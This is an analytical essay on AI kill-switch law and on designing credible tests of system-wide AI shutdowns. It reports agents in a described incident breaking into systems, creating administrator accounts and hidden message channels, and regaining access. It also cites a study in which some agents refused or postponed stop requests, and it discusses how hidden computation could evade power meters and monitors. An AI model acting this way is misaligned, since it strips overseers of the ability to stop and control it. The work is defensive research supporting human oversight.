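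The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the official summary of advice released on 18 November, recommends that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story, describes the companies' duty as demonstrating that they can shut models down in emergencies. The state could order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

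The differences between these phrases could decide what companies have to do. An auditor could verify a protocol just by reading it. A company could demonstrate its ability to shut down a system once, at a time of its choosing, and never again. Only the September wording requires the evidence to stay current.

Even a requirement for "ongoing" checks needs to specify how often they happen. Take the software company that makes ten releases a day, each with an assumed 0.1% chance of breaking the stop. If an auditor checked the stop once a year, there would be a 73% chance that it was broken on an average day and a 97% chance just before the next check. With weekly checks, the average would fall to about 3.4%. Auditors usually inspect once a year, which suits a valve much better than software.

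The auditors would also need the skill and independence to fail a company. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for the independent organisations. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel soft pressure to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they can keep working with them. The November advice includes revocable licences and suggests that officials consider assigning evaluations themselves instead of letting companies hire their auditors.

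Another recommendation would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The 15-day deadline comes from *California SB 53* (2025), the state's existing law on advanced AI, which took effect in 2026. A kill switch would be an addition to that law.

California legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that he wants "real shutdown authority" in law. But Congress could limit what the state can require. A separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in third-party auditing and incident reporting, and an independent check of a kill switch closely resembles third-party auditing. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal rules,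 but no new bill text had followed by late that month.

### An earlier veto and a European stop button

California nearly enacted a shutdown law two years earlier. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, better known as SB 1047, would have required developers, before they began training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The definition covered training and every copy and modified version under the developer's control, but not copies that customers controlled. It was still clearer than the 2026 House bill, which leaves "shut down" undefined. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits of compliance, but no specific test of the shutdown. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that it would curtail innovation, as CalMatters reported.

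The European Union's AI Act requires a way to stop "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it, through a stop button or something similar, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before putting it on the market, to ensure that it meets the requirements in the same part of the Act. These include Article 14, so the provider must test the stop too, although Article 14 itself doesn't mention this.

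This stop is narrower, however, because it lets someone in a personnel department halt one hiring system while the underlying model keeps serving everyone else. The test comes before sale, and Article 9, at least, sets no fixed interval for repeating it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

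| Rule | Status | Time allowed for the stop | Test before an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee in late November 2026 | None given | No |
| SB 53, California | In force | No shutdown duty | No |
| California's November advice | Not yet a bill | "Immediate", if the state orders it | Companies would have to demonstrate the ability |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | "Promptly" | Not specifically, but a yearly audit |
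| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Adopted, with a delay proposed | None given | Yes, before sale |

### Less than 90 minutes

The US government's 12 June order against foreign access to two Anthropic models was the year's most informative event about stop time. It was a real order, and it reportedly gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw a model.

This shutdown was easy in some respects. Officials had already done the detecting and deciding, so Anthropic had only to send the command, deliver it, and see that it took effect. The models weren't resisting and nobody had stolen the passwords. The deadline is not a measure of stop time, which runs from the decision until the last targeted activity has ceased. Requests already under way or leftover scripts can keep running after a model has disappeared from the company's menu.

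The order concerned foreign access, but according to Small Wars Journal, users everywhere lost the models. A plausible reason is that separating foreign users from American ones was harder in the time available than switching everything off. The House bill lists suspending particular accounts as well as a complete shutdown, and its sponsors also want Homeland Security to consider intermediate steps, such as slowing a model down or moving services that depend on it to a backup. A company that has practised only a complete shutdown may not be able to carry out the other options within 90 minutes.

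The June order shows that a government can get a leading model withdrawn at short notice when the company cooperates. But one success in one attempt is very little evidence about the next. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a stop that fails up to 95% of the time. Details of which steps took longest and what went wrong would be more useful. Exchanges published that sort of detail after the market halts of March 2020.

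### When the company can't or won't stop

The June episode relied on a company that controlled its model and obeyed. Colgan and colleagues, at Brown University, ask what happens otherwise. They arrange the possible responses to an AI system that has escaped control as a ladder of six rungs, from the least disruptive to the most:

| Rung | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
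| Voluntary disconnection and withdrawal of passwords | Developer, cloud company | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shutdown of the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised |
| Forced disconnection from the internet | Network companies | Authorities miss one of many connections |
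| Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent has computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues argue that the six rungs would fail together, because a capable AI system could cause several of the failures, for instance by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise order a stop. This would be a common-cause failure brought about by an adversary. If each rung failed independently in one emergency out of five, all six would fail in only about one out of 15,600. If such a system defeated all six in just 1% of emergencies, complete failure would be about 150 times as likely.

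In their main example, which is less dramatic than a takeover, a medium-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented machines in a shared data centre. The licence gives the developer no operational control, so it can't shut the agent down. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new passwords for itself, so nobody has a complete list of its access. The machines are in a known building, so cutting off the electricity seems the obvious response.

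Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an AI agent quickly. Their paper describes five ways an order to do so could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent is running, backup power on site, and doubts about which officials have the authority. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site and weren't written for a building that endangers people thousands of miles away. The realistic route is a court order, but the agent may copy itself to other machines while officials wait for one.

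Colgan and colleagues call the legal powers for cutting off a building's internet connections "ill-suited, untested, or both". A judge, a utility and a data centre operator could at least work through a mock court application in a day, and find out whom to telephone and which statute to cite. Colgan and colleagues also think current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

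Their analysis covers only data centres in the United States and leaves aside any agent that can move to new machines faster than officials can issue orders. Cutting the power is unlikely to stop such an agent anyway. They also point out that running a model takes much less computing than training it, so the sites that matter are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the huge buildings where companies train their models.

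### What happens when data centres lose the grid

Accidents have already tested the last step in a shutdown, disconnecting data centres from the grid. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a fault struck a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, where many data centres are located. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation for the regional grid operator PJM, reports that about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power. This was the largest such transfer PJM had seen. Wharton lists similar events in July 2024 and February 2025. NERC's *Incident Review* reports that about 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid in one earlier case.

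For someone trying to stop an AI system, a smooth switch to backup power is a failure, as is an orchestrator's quick replacement of a killed agent. But these events didn't reproduce every condition of a deliberate power cut. A line fault can show whether the backup starts, but whether a shutdown order worked would also depend on how long the fuel lasted and whether anyone could deliver more.

A power cut would work only if someone also disabled the backup generators. These belong to the data centre's operator, and an operator who cooperated could switch off the machines directly. If the operator didn't cooperate, officials would have to get into the building, past the kind of locked doors that delayed Facebook's own engineers in 2021.

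A power cut across many sites would also affect everyone else on the grid. In PJM's account, the Virginia transfer came in two waves. The loss of the first 2,970 megawatts of demand raised the voltage on the system, which drove another 1,099 megawatts of data centres off the grid. (The sum is slightly more than Wharton's total.) Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a power station, but according to NERC's review they had not anticipated the sudden loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand. Officials who wanted to black out a group of data centres deliberately would have to agree with the grid operator on the order and pace of the cuts, preferably in advance.

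## What a credible test of a system-wide AI shutdown would involve

Cutting the power is a last resort for when a developer can't or won't stop its models. A developer that still controls its models would use its own commands, and it could rehearse that without involving a utility or a judge. The rehearsal is credible if it would persuade someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a hospital that relies on the models, that a real stop would work.

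### One model, one developer or every host

A "system-wide" stop can cover one model, everything that one developer runs, or every copy of a model wherever it runs. The June order led to the narrowest kind of stop. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, while its other models remained available.

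| Scope | Who has to act | What can keep running after a successful stop |
|---|---|---|
| One model, all users | The developer and the cloud companies that offer the model | Agents that switch to another model |
| One developer, all models | The same companies, plus every internal team with its own copy | Scripts on customers' computers, and other developers' models |
| One model, all hosts | Everyone who holds a copy | Copies that nobody has listed |

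The June stop reached well beyond Anthropic's own website. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and GitHub's coding assistant lost Fable 5 at once. Running sessions failed, and new requests fell back to an older model. The fallback helped customers, but it could also have let a harmful agent carry on. So before a test, a company has to decide whether it wants to withdraw a model or halt the work that agents are doing with it.

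It can be hard to find every running version of even one model. After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down the family of research models behind it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says staff had reported all of the family's work shut down by 23 July. They later found another version of the model still running, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July, so the shutdown finished six days later than first reported.

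No test can cover weights that have been published, stolen or copied to hardware outside the developer's control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that would work only with valid authorisation. Such chips could stop unlisted copies, but only if every advanced chip had the mechanism. Until then, a test of a model with published weights can show only that the named hosts stopped.

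### Nine conditions

Neither the House kill switch bill nor California's November advice explains how a company should run a test. Nine conditions would make one credible:

- The company writes down the scope and the pass mark beforehand.
- Staff send the real stop command.
- The system is carrying its real load.
- The responders don't know when the test will happen.
- At least one thing that they normally rely on is missing.
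- Someone independent measures the residual activity.
- The same person keeps watching for work that restarts.
- The test includes restoring the service.
- The company reports the results.

*Safe AI Evaluation* recommends independent checks, a search for anything that could restart, and a review before work resumes. Its advice is for evaluations inside contained environments, so applying it to a commercial service goes beyond its intended scope. The other six conditions are new proposals that borrow from drills and tests in other industries. Requiring all nine together is also a new proposal.

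### A pass mark before the result

Without a written pass mark, a company can decide afterwards that whatever happened was good enough. It can also take credit for a coincidence. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, most of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and that nobody knows why. If OpenAI had sent an untested stop command a minute earlier, the command would have appeared to work.

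In a small test, a control group that receives no command guards against this mistake. A system-wide shutdown leaves no control group, but the company could send the command to each of its cloud providers in random order, a minute or two apart. With three providers there are only six possible orders, so activity stopping in the same order would by itself be weak evidence that the commands caused it. If activity at each provider also stopped within seconds of its command, coincidence would be very unlikely.

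The pass mark needs to specify how quickly the system must stop, how much activity may remain, how long monitoring must continue afterwards and how quickly service must be restored. No activity should remain, except from harmless programs listed before the test. Companies may prefer to allow a small percentage, since something harmless always seems to be left over, but the list already covers that. Even 0.1% of 60,000 agents is 60 agents, and a percentage doesn't distinguish a forgotten logging program from an agent that is still attacking someone.

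### The real command at real load

A test version of the command may use a different account, route or set of permissions from the real one, as the weekly tests on the Deepwater Horizon did. The scale of the command matters too. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. It works by blocking the credentials the agent needs. A customer who has only halted one agent has little evidence that the switch would halt the whole account.

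A large stop can also take much longer than a small one. Suppose 60,000 agents hold ten credentials each and the login service can cancel 2,000 credentials a second. Cancelling them all takes five minutes, whereas a test with ten agents takes a twentieth of a second. If the agents are creating 500 new credentials a second, the full stop takes six minutes and 40 seconds. The stop should therefore block new credentials before it cancels old ones, but the small test would not show this.

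Agents may also have created things that no inventory lists. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

### The hospitals and firms that depend on the service

The obvious objection to stopping a real service under real load is that customers need it. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and says organisations need a plan for one. The US government's AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), also calls for planning to minimise the effects on critical services when AI systems fail.

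The June stop gives some idea of the disruption a test could cause. Mythos 5 was a limited preview that companies used to find weaknesses in their own software. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift its order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). But they were protesting against an open-ended ban that ended up lasting 18 days, while a test would last minutes.

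A service that promises 99.9% availability may be down for about 526 minutes a year. An eight-minute shutdown would use 1.5% of that allowance, or 13% for the last customers restored if they waited another hour. Most firms should be able to bear that once a year. If a firm can't, an ordinary outage could expose the same problem at a worse time.

This reply is weaker for a hospital whose staff use the model to make decisions about patients. The developer could exempt hospitals, but then the stop would never have been tested on their accounts, and a harmful agent might be using one. Staff would also have to decide what to do about hospitals for the first time in a real emergency. *Safe AI Evaluation* suggests a better rule, under which a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops if a service must continue. The replacement has to run on something outside the test, such as another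 developer's model, and the hospital should use it for a while before relying on it. The developer would probably have to pay for this. If no replacement works, the developer should postpone the full stop, and the hospital should ask whether it can safely depend on the model at all.

### An unannounced hour and something missing

Before the breach at Hugging Face, the main weakness was in deciding to stop. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that OpenAI took the affected service offline only after it failed on 4 July. An announced test would not have exposed this weakness, because everyone taking part would already know they were supposed to stop.

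OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, under the company's 30-minute rule, responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity if they can't show in time that the alert is false. A surprise test would show what the written rule can't, which is how a tired engineer responds to an ambiguous alert.

To include detection in the test, the organisers can start a harmless program that imitates a misbehaving agent and wait for the monitors to notice it. The monitors may miss it. Axios reported that Anthropic, in work on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tested its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The organisers should therefore set a time limit, perhaps an hour, after which they record a failure to detect and raise the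 alarm themselves so that the rest of the test can continue.

The drill should take away something that a real emergency could plausibly remove, such as the connection to one region, the login system or the usual decision-maker. The organisers can choose it at random on the day. They can simulate the loss without disrupting customers, for example by barring the response team from the normal login system while leaving it working for everyone else. This is less realistic than a true outage, because the system's own programs can still log in, so the company should also switch off the login service in an isolated copy of the system.

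Making the test a surprise conflicts with the need to warn hospitals. The company can announce a window of several weeks to customers and staff, and have critical customers use their replacements for the AI throughout it. Only two or three organisers need to know the exact hour of the shutdown.

### If the agents know that it is a drill

An AI system might stop when asked in a test but resist in an emergency. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how agents respond to stop requests. It turned recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests by cutting a recording at a random point, inserting a request to stop, and giving the conversation to a model as if the work so far were its own. The model could then stop, postpone, refuse or carry on. It could also check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

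They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and recorded sessions of real developers from SWE-chat. The design had 63,000 tests, with six versions of the request made at ten points in each recording. The versions ranged from a plain stop instruction to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget.

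| Model | Stopped, software repairs | Stopped, command-line tasks | Stopped, developer sessions | Refused, postponed or carried on, command-line tasks | The same, with no signature to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 98.8% | 100% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 93.9% | 99.9% | 0% | 23.0% |
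| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4% | 73.9% | 89.9% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6% | 71.5% | 97.4% | 8.5% | 6.7% |

The figures for stopping and not complying don't add up to 100% because some replies, often empty or garbled ones, did neither. Biyani and colleagues use the rate of refusing, postponing or carrying on as their main measure, which makes sense for studying a model's behaviour. For a shutdown, the share that clearly stopped is more useful, because an unclear reply can't be counted as a stop.

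Across all seven models, agents refused, postponed or carried on working in 3.6% of replies on the command-line tasks. At that rate, a request to 60,000 agents would leave about 2,200 of them working. Some agents tried to finish their task first, and others questioned whether the request was genuine. On the developer sessions, 61% of the replies that didn't comply came after the agent had successfully checked the request's signature.

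Removing the signature made most models much less likely to comply. But when Biyani and colleagues hid forged stop requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen 3.8 obeyed none. If a company trains its agents to obey any message that tells them to stop, an attacker can shut them down too.

Biyani and colleagues measured how obvious the tests were by asking two other language models to estimate the probability that each conversation was an evaluation. The developer sessions scored 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it, so the request was a strong clue. Even so, 0.79 was about the same as the average of 0.81 for ordinary conversations in a separate collection, while both benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. Recordings of real work therefore make better tests, although outside judges can't show whether the tested models noticed they were being tested.

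The researchers blocked the agents' task commands but never stopped a live process, and a reply agreeing to stop doesn't prove that a program has ended. They also didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent the request from arriving. A company could use *ShutdownMod* after each new model to see how much of the work a polite request will stop, but it would still need a live stop test.

A stop that doesn't need the agent's agreement is the better answer to the worry about drills. If the company withdraws the agent's credentials and shuts down its machine, the agent's opinion of the request no longer matters. An unannounced test with the real command also gives the agent few clues that it is a drill. This answer is convincing for what happens after the command but less so for what happens before it, because an agent that expects a real stop might hide keys or copies that it wouldn't bother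 to hide before a drill. No drill can rule that out, though long monitoring afterwards might uncover some of what it hid.

### Counting what is left

Someone other than the team that sends the shutdown command should also check what is still running. The team's tools may share the fault that caused a shutdown to fail, and the team has an interest in passing the test. An independent auditor could take readings from the electricity supply, the network and the AI chips (accelerators).

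Even the chips' own readings can be false. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the readings pass through software that the operator controls, which could invent them or replay old ones. An agent with administrator access might be able to do the same. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip and used five-second recordings to distinguish training, answering requests and non-AI work. The method was 97% accurate on models it hadn't seen before, which is good evidence that an outside probe can work. But they counted an idle chip as non-AI work, so the 97% doesn't show how well the probe distinguishes a stopped chip from one running an ordinary program.

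Power readings alone can miss a lot of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared computing an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. On NVIDIA A100 chips, the worst-case limit was 116% of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of work. It can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the strictest restrictions on the operator, the limit fell to 5.9%.

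Their formula for the energy limit, in simplified notation, is:

largest hidden share = h(r_high − r_low)/r_hidden + ΔE/(r_hidden × C)

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity, C, that declared work uses. A declared operation uses between r_low and r_high in energy, and a hidden one uses at least r_hidden. ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy that goes to everything else, such as fans and idle chips. The first term reflects how much hidden work the declared work can mask, since outsiders don't know exactly how much energy the declared work needed. After a complete stop there is no declared work, so h is zero and the first term disappears. A power meter is therefore better at checking that everything has stopped than at checking that a company has stayed below a limit.

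Uncertainty about how much power idle chips draw can hide computation that continues after a shutdown. Suppose an idle chip draws between 60 and 90 watts, and working at full load adds 300 watts. In a hall of 10,000 chips, the total idle draw is uncertain by 300 kilowatts, enough to hide 1,000 chips at full load. A meter on each chip would reveal those 1,000 busy chips, but could miss the same amount of work spread thinly over all 10,000. Switching the machines off removes nearly all the uncertainty, but makes the restart slower.

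*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a few standard power meters may be enough for a whole data centre, but precise readings for each chip may require altering the servers to fit a measuring device between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. It also recommends inspecting for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that combining sources helps because an attacker would have to falsify all of them.

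| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Whether many chips are still working | A few busy chips in a large hall, or power from an unmetered source |
| Network traffic | Whether anything still communicates with other machines | Work that stays inside one machine |
| Chip activity | Which chips are busy | Work on ordinary processors, or falsified readings |
| List of running programs and logins | Small scripts and unused credentials | Anything outside the machines and accounts that it covers |

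The last row is necessary because a leftover script that runs on an ordinary processor and uses almost no power could still delete a database.

### Work that outlives its agent

Stopping an agent can set off new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The shutdown controller has to disable that task before it stops the agent. It also has to disable saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings, which can restart work. Afterwards, an independent verifier checks for running programs, waiting tasks and access that still works. The agents and the shutdown software must not be able to change the verifier's criteria or records.

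In the July incident, material that agents left behind remained usable by later ones. On 13 July agents obtained a key that let them create administrator passwords. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents from a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping only the first model wouldn't have prevented this. Agents working on an unrelated run could also read the store.

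A 24-hour watch would have missed that second use. It would also catch a weekly job only about one time in seven, and a monthly job about one time in 30. A 31-day watch covers both. The watch can run alongside the restored service if the company labels every task before the stop and gives new labels to whatever it restarts. Any activity that carries an old label is then residual. The company can also keep the old credentials on record but disabled, and raise an alarm when something tries to use one.

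### Restoring the service without restoring the problem

A test should include restoring service, because restoring it can undo the shutdown. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the service that agents had been using as a message board, which happened to erase the messages. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, according to CyberScoop. By the next day, OpenAI says, agents had found another way to leave messages for each other. The leaders handling the incident hadn't known about the message board, so they repaired the service without dealing with the behaviour.

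A company should therefore restore from a checked configuration, issue new credentials and block access to saved agent memories until someone has reviewed them. The delay will annoy customers, who want their unfinished work back immediately. During a short test, the company could return ordinary chat histories at once and hold back only instructions that can start work automatically. The person who approves the restart should not be the manager whose project is waiting for it.

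The June stop ended in stages. Open Source For You's *Claude Models Restored As OpenAI Bends To Gated White House Previews* reports that access to Fable 5 returned after the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, with new safeguards that pass risky coding requests to older models, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations. A test that only practises turning everything back on would not cover restoring one model without the other.

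### Publishing a bad result

The company should publish the results, because a test can't persuade outsiders who never see them. The report should give the scope, the pass mark, the stop time, the kinds and number of leftovers, what was missing, the restoration time and the date by which each fault will be fixed. Hundreds of millions of people could notice the June stop, yet it left little to measure. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m., and its website showed the model as unavailable "within hours", according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, but "within hours" is too vague to give a stop time.

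Companies can reasonably object that a report of weaknesses would help attackers, for example by naming an unprotected server. A company could give such technical details only to the auditor and the regulator until it has repaired the faults. It could still publish the main figures soon after the test, because attackers gain little from learning that a stop took 11 minutes or that three scheduled jobs survived it.

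The auditor also needs the right to disagree in public. After the July incident, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the models' behaviour. Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's redactions had removed important information, and that it and OpenAI couldn't agree on how to describe what was removed. Security concerns may have justified some of the redactions. An auditor's contract could reduce such disputes by listing, before the test, the figures the company may not withhold.

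Legal liability is a harder objection. A customer might sue over the outage, and if someone later got hurt, the record of a failed test would show that the company had known about the fault. Contracts can deal with much of the first problem by allowing one short test in an announced window. The second problem gives companies a reason not to test. Lawmakers could limit a grace period like the House bill's to faults that a company finds in a test, reports and repairs on time. A cautious lawyer might still advise against testing, which is a good argument for making the test compulsory.

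### One developer, three cloud providers

Suppose a developer runs 60,000 agents on three cloud providers, each with four regions. It sells a chat service, a coding agent and direct access for businesses. A first attempt at a full shutdown would probably expose many faults at once, so starting there would be reckless. The developer can work through six stages, each of which has to pass before the next begins.

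| Stage | Pass mark | Finding that halts the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory check | Every machine on the providers' bills has a named use and owner | A running model that nobody had listed |
| Tabletop exercise | Within 15 minutes, the group names who can order the stop and who will carry it out at each provider | A provider that would wait for a new contract or a court order |
| Isolated copy | No old work is active five minutes after the command, or during 31 simulated days | Work that restarts without a person's decision |
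| One region | No old work is active there after five minutes, and other regions run normally | Agents or their tasks reappear in another region |
| One product | All three providers meet the five-minute limit, and the product is back within 30 minutes | One provider never receives the command, or a critical customer's replacement fails |
| Full stop | No old work is active anywhere after five minutes or in the next 31 days, and every service is back within an hour | Any residual activity, or harm to a person |

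The inventory check starts with the providers' bills because a provider charges for a machine even if no customer uses it. The developer therefore has a good chance of finding a little-used model version like the one OpenAI found on 29 July. Staff then compare the bills with the login service's records and the list of scheduled jobs.

For the tabletop exercise, the developer invites people from all three providers and a hospital. In the scenario, an agent attacks other companies while the chief executive is on a plane. If a provider's representative has to ask a lawyer whether a phone call is enough to authorize the shutdown, the group has found a delay that engineering can't fix. The developer settles that question before going further.

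Engineers use the isolated copy to test conditions too dangerous to create in the real service. They switch off the copy's login system, flood its scheduler with as many requests as 60,000 agents would make, and include a program that starts work when its agent goes silent. They then move the copy's clock forward by 31 days over a few hours to see whether anything starts running. The copy can't show whether the real providers will respond, and some programs may behave oddly when the clock jumps, so a pass only justifies going on to test the real service.

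In the one-region test, the real shutdown command goes to about 5,000 agents at an hour the responders don't know. The other 11 regions act as a control group. The organisers forbid the team to use its normal connection to the region, so the command has to go through a backup route. If the stopped tasks restart in another region, the system has handled the shutdown as an accidental failure. The developer then has to change how its scheduler recovers from failures and repeat the test on an isolated copy before returning to this stage.

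The one-product test stops the coding agent at all three providers. It is the first live test of whether one order reaches them all, and the auditor compares their separate readings. Some customers may have set their agents to switch to the developer's business service when the coding agent fails. Those agents would keep running there under another name, so the auditor also searches that service for their old labels.

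For the full stop, the developer announces a four-week window for the test, and critical customers move to their replacements. Nobody on the response team knows the hour. The usual decision-maker doesn't answer the phone, so the deputy has to give the order. Activity has to end everywhere within five minutes, and the system then stays off for three more minutes while the auditor takes readings. The service then returns region by region so that customers don't all reconnect at once.

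If anything is still active after five minutes, the team cuts it off through a backup route it has already tested. It can restore the products whose work has all stopped, because keeping a hospital or a small firm offline wouldn't help find the fault. Any product with work still active stays off until someone can explain what kept running. The developer then returns to the earliest stage that could have caught the fault, and does the same whenever it adds a fourth provider or changes how its agents start work.

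## Measuring how much of a shutdown a test covers

Suppose the developer with 60,000 agents finishes the last stage of its test programme and announces that the stop covered 98% of the system. A hospital deciding whether to trust the stop can't do much with that number until it knows what the 98% is a share of. For a shutdown, at least four denominators matter:

- Task coverage is the share of running tasks that the stop reached. A task here is anything that can keep acting, such as an agent, a script or a scheduled job.
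- Path coverage is the share of command paths that the test used. A command path is one complete route from whoever or whatever starts the stop to the machines that must obey it.
- Fault coverage is the share of a list of faults that the team has deliberately introduced to see whether the stop still works.
- Condition coverage is the share of working conditions in which the team has tried the stop, such as load, time of day, staffing and missing components.

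One test can score very differently on each measure. Suppose either a person at a console or an automatic trigger can start the developer's stop, the order can travel by a normal or a backup route, and it has to reach three cloud providers. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 paths. In the full stop, a deputy gives the order at the console and it goes by the normal route to all three providers, which uses three paths. The earlier one-region test used a fourth, the backup route to one provider. So the developer may have reached every task while using only a third of the paths, none of which begins with the automatic trigger.

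A test can also cover only part of a shutdown path. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) introduces a benchmark for an external kill switch, which is text placed on a web page to make a malicious agent stop when it reads the page. The method can fail because the agent never sees the text, or because it sees the text and carries on. The benchmark shows the text to the agent every time, so its results are an upper bound on how well the whole method works. If 90% of agents that see the text stop, but only 60% of agents would see it, the method stops 54% of them.

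Fault coverage has the least reliable denominator because it includes only the faults somebody has thought of. Lineage-driven fault injection makes the list less arbitrary by working backwards from a good outcome, but only for components in the model. Fault coverage also can't replace C, the share of faults that an imperfect test reveals, because C depends on how often each fault occurs. A team that tries nine of 60 listed faults has a fault coverage of 15%, but those nine might account for most real failures or almost none.

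### Conditions in pairs

Suppose the developer wants to test a shutdown under four conditions. The load can be normal or at its peak, the time can be day or night, the usual decision-maker can be available or absent, and either all components are working, the login service is down or the link to one region is down. Testing every combination would take 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 live stops, more than customers would tolerate. Three stops are enough to include each of the nine settings at least once, but they could easily miss a fault that appears only when the login service fails at night.

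Pairwise testing is a compromise in which every pair of settings occurs together in at least one test. There are 30 such pairs here, and six drills cover them all:

| Drill | Load | Time | Usual decision-maker | Missing component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Day | Available | Nothing |
| 2 | Peak | Night | Absent | Nothing |
| 3 | Normal | Day | Absent | Login service |
| 4 | Peak | Night | Available | Login service |
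| 5 | Normal | Night | Available | Link to one region |
| 6 | Peak | Day | Absent | Link to one region |

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) gives the general definition. The t-way coverage of a set of tests is the number of combinations of t settings that occur in it, divided by the number of valid ones. With well-chosen drills, the example works out as follows:

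| Drills | Single settings | Pairs | Triples | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can still cover all 180 pairs.

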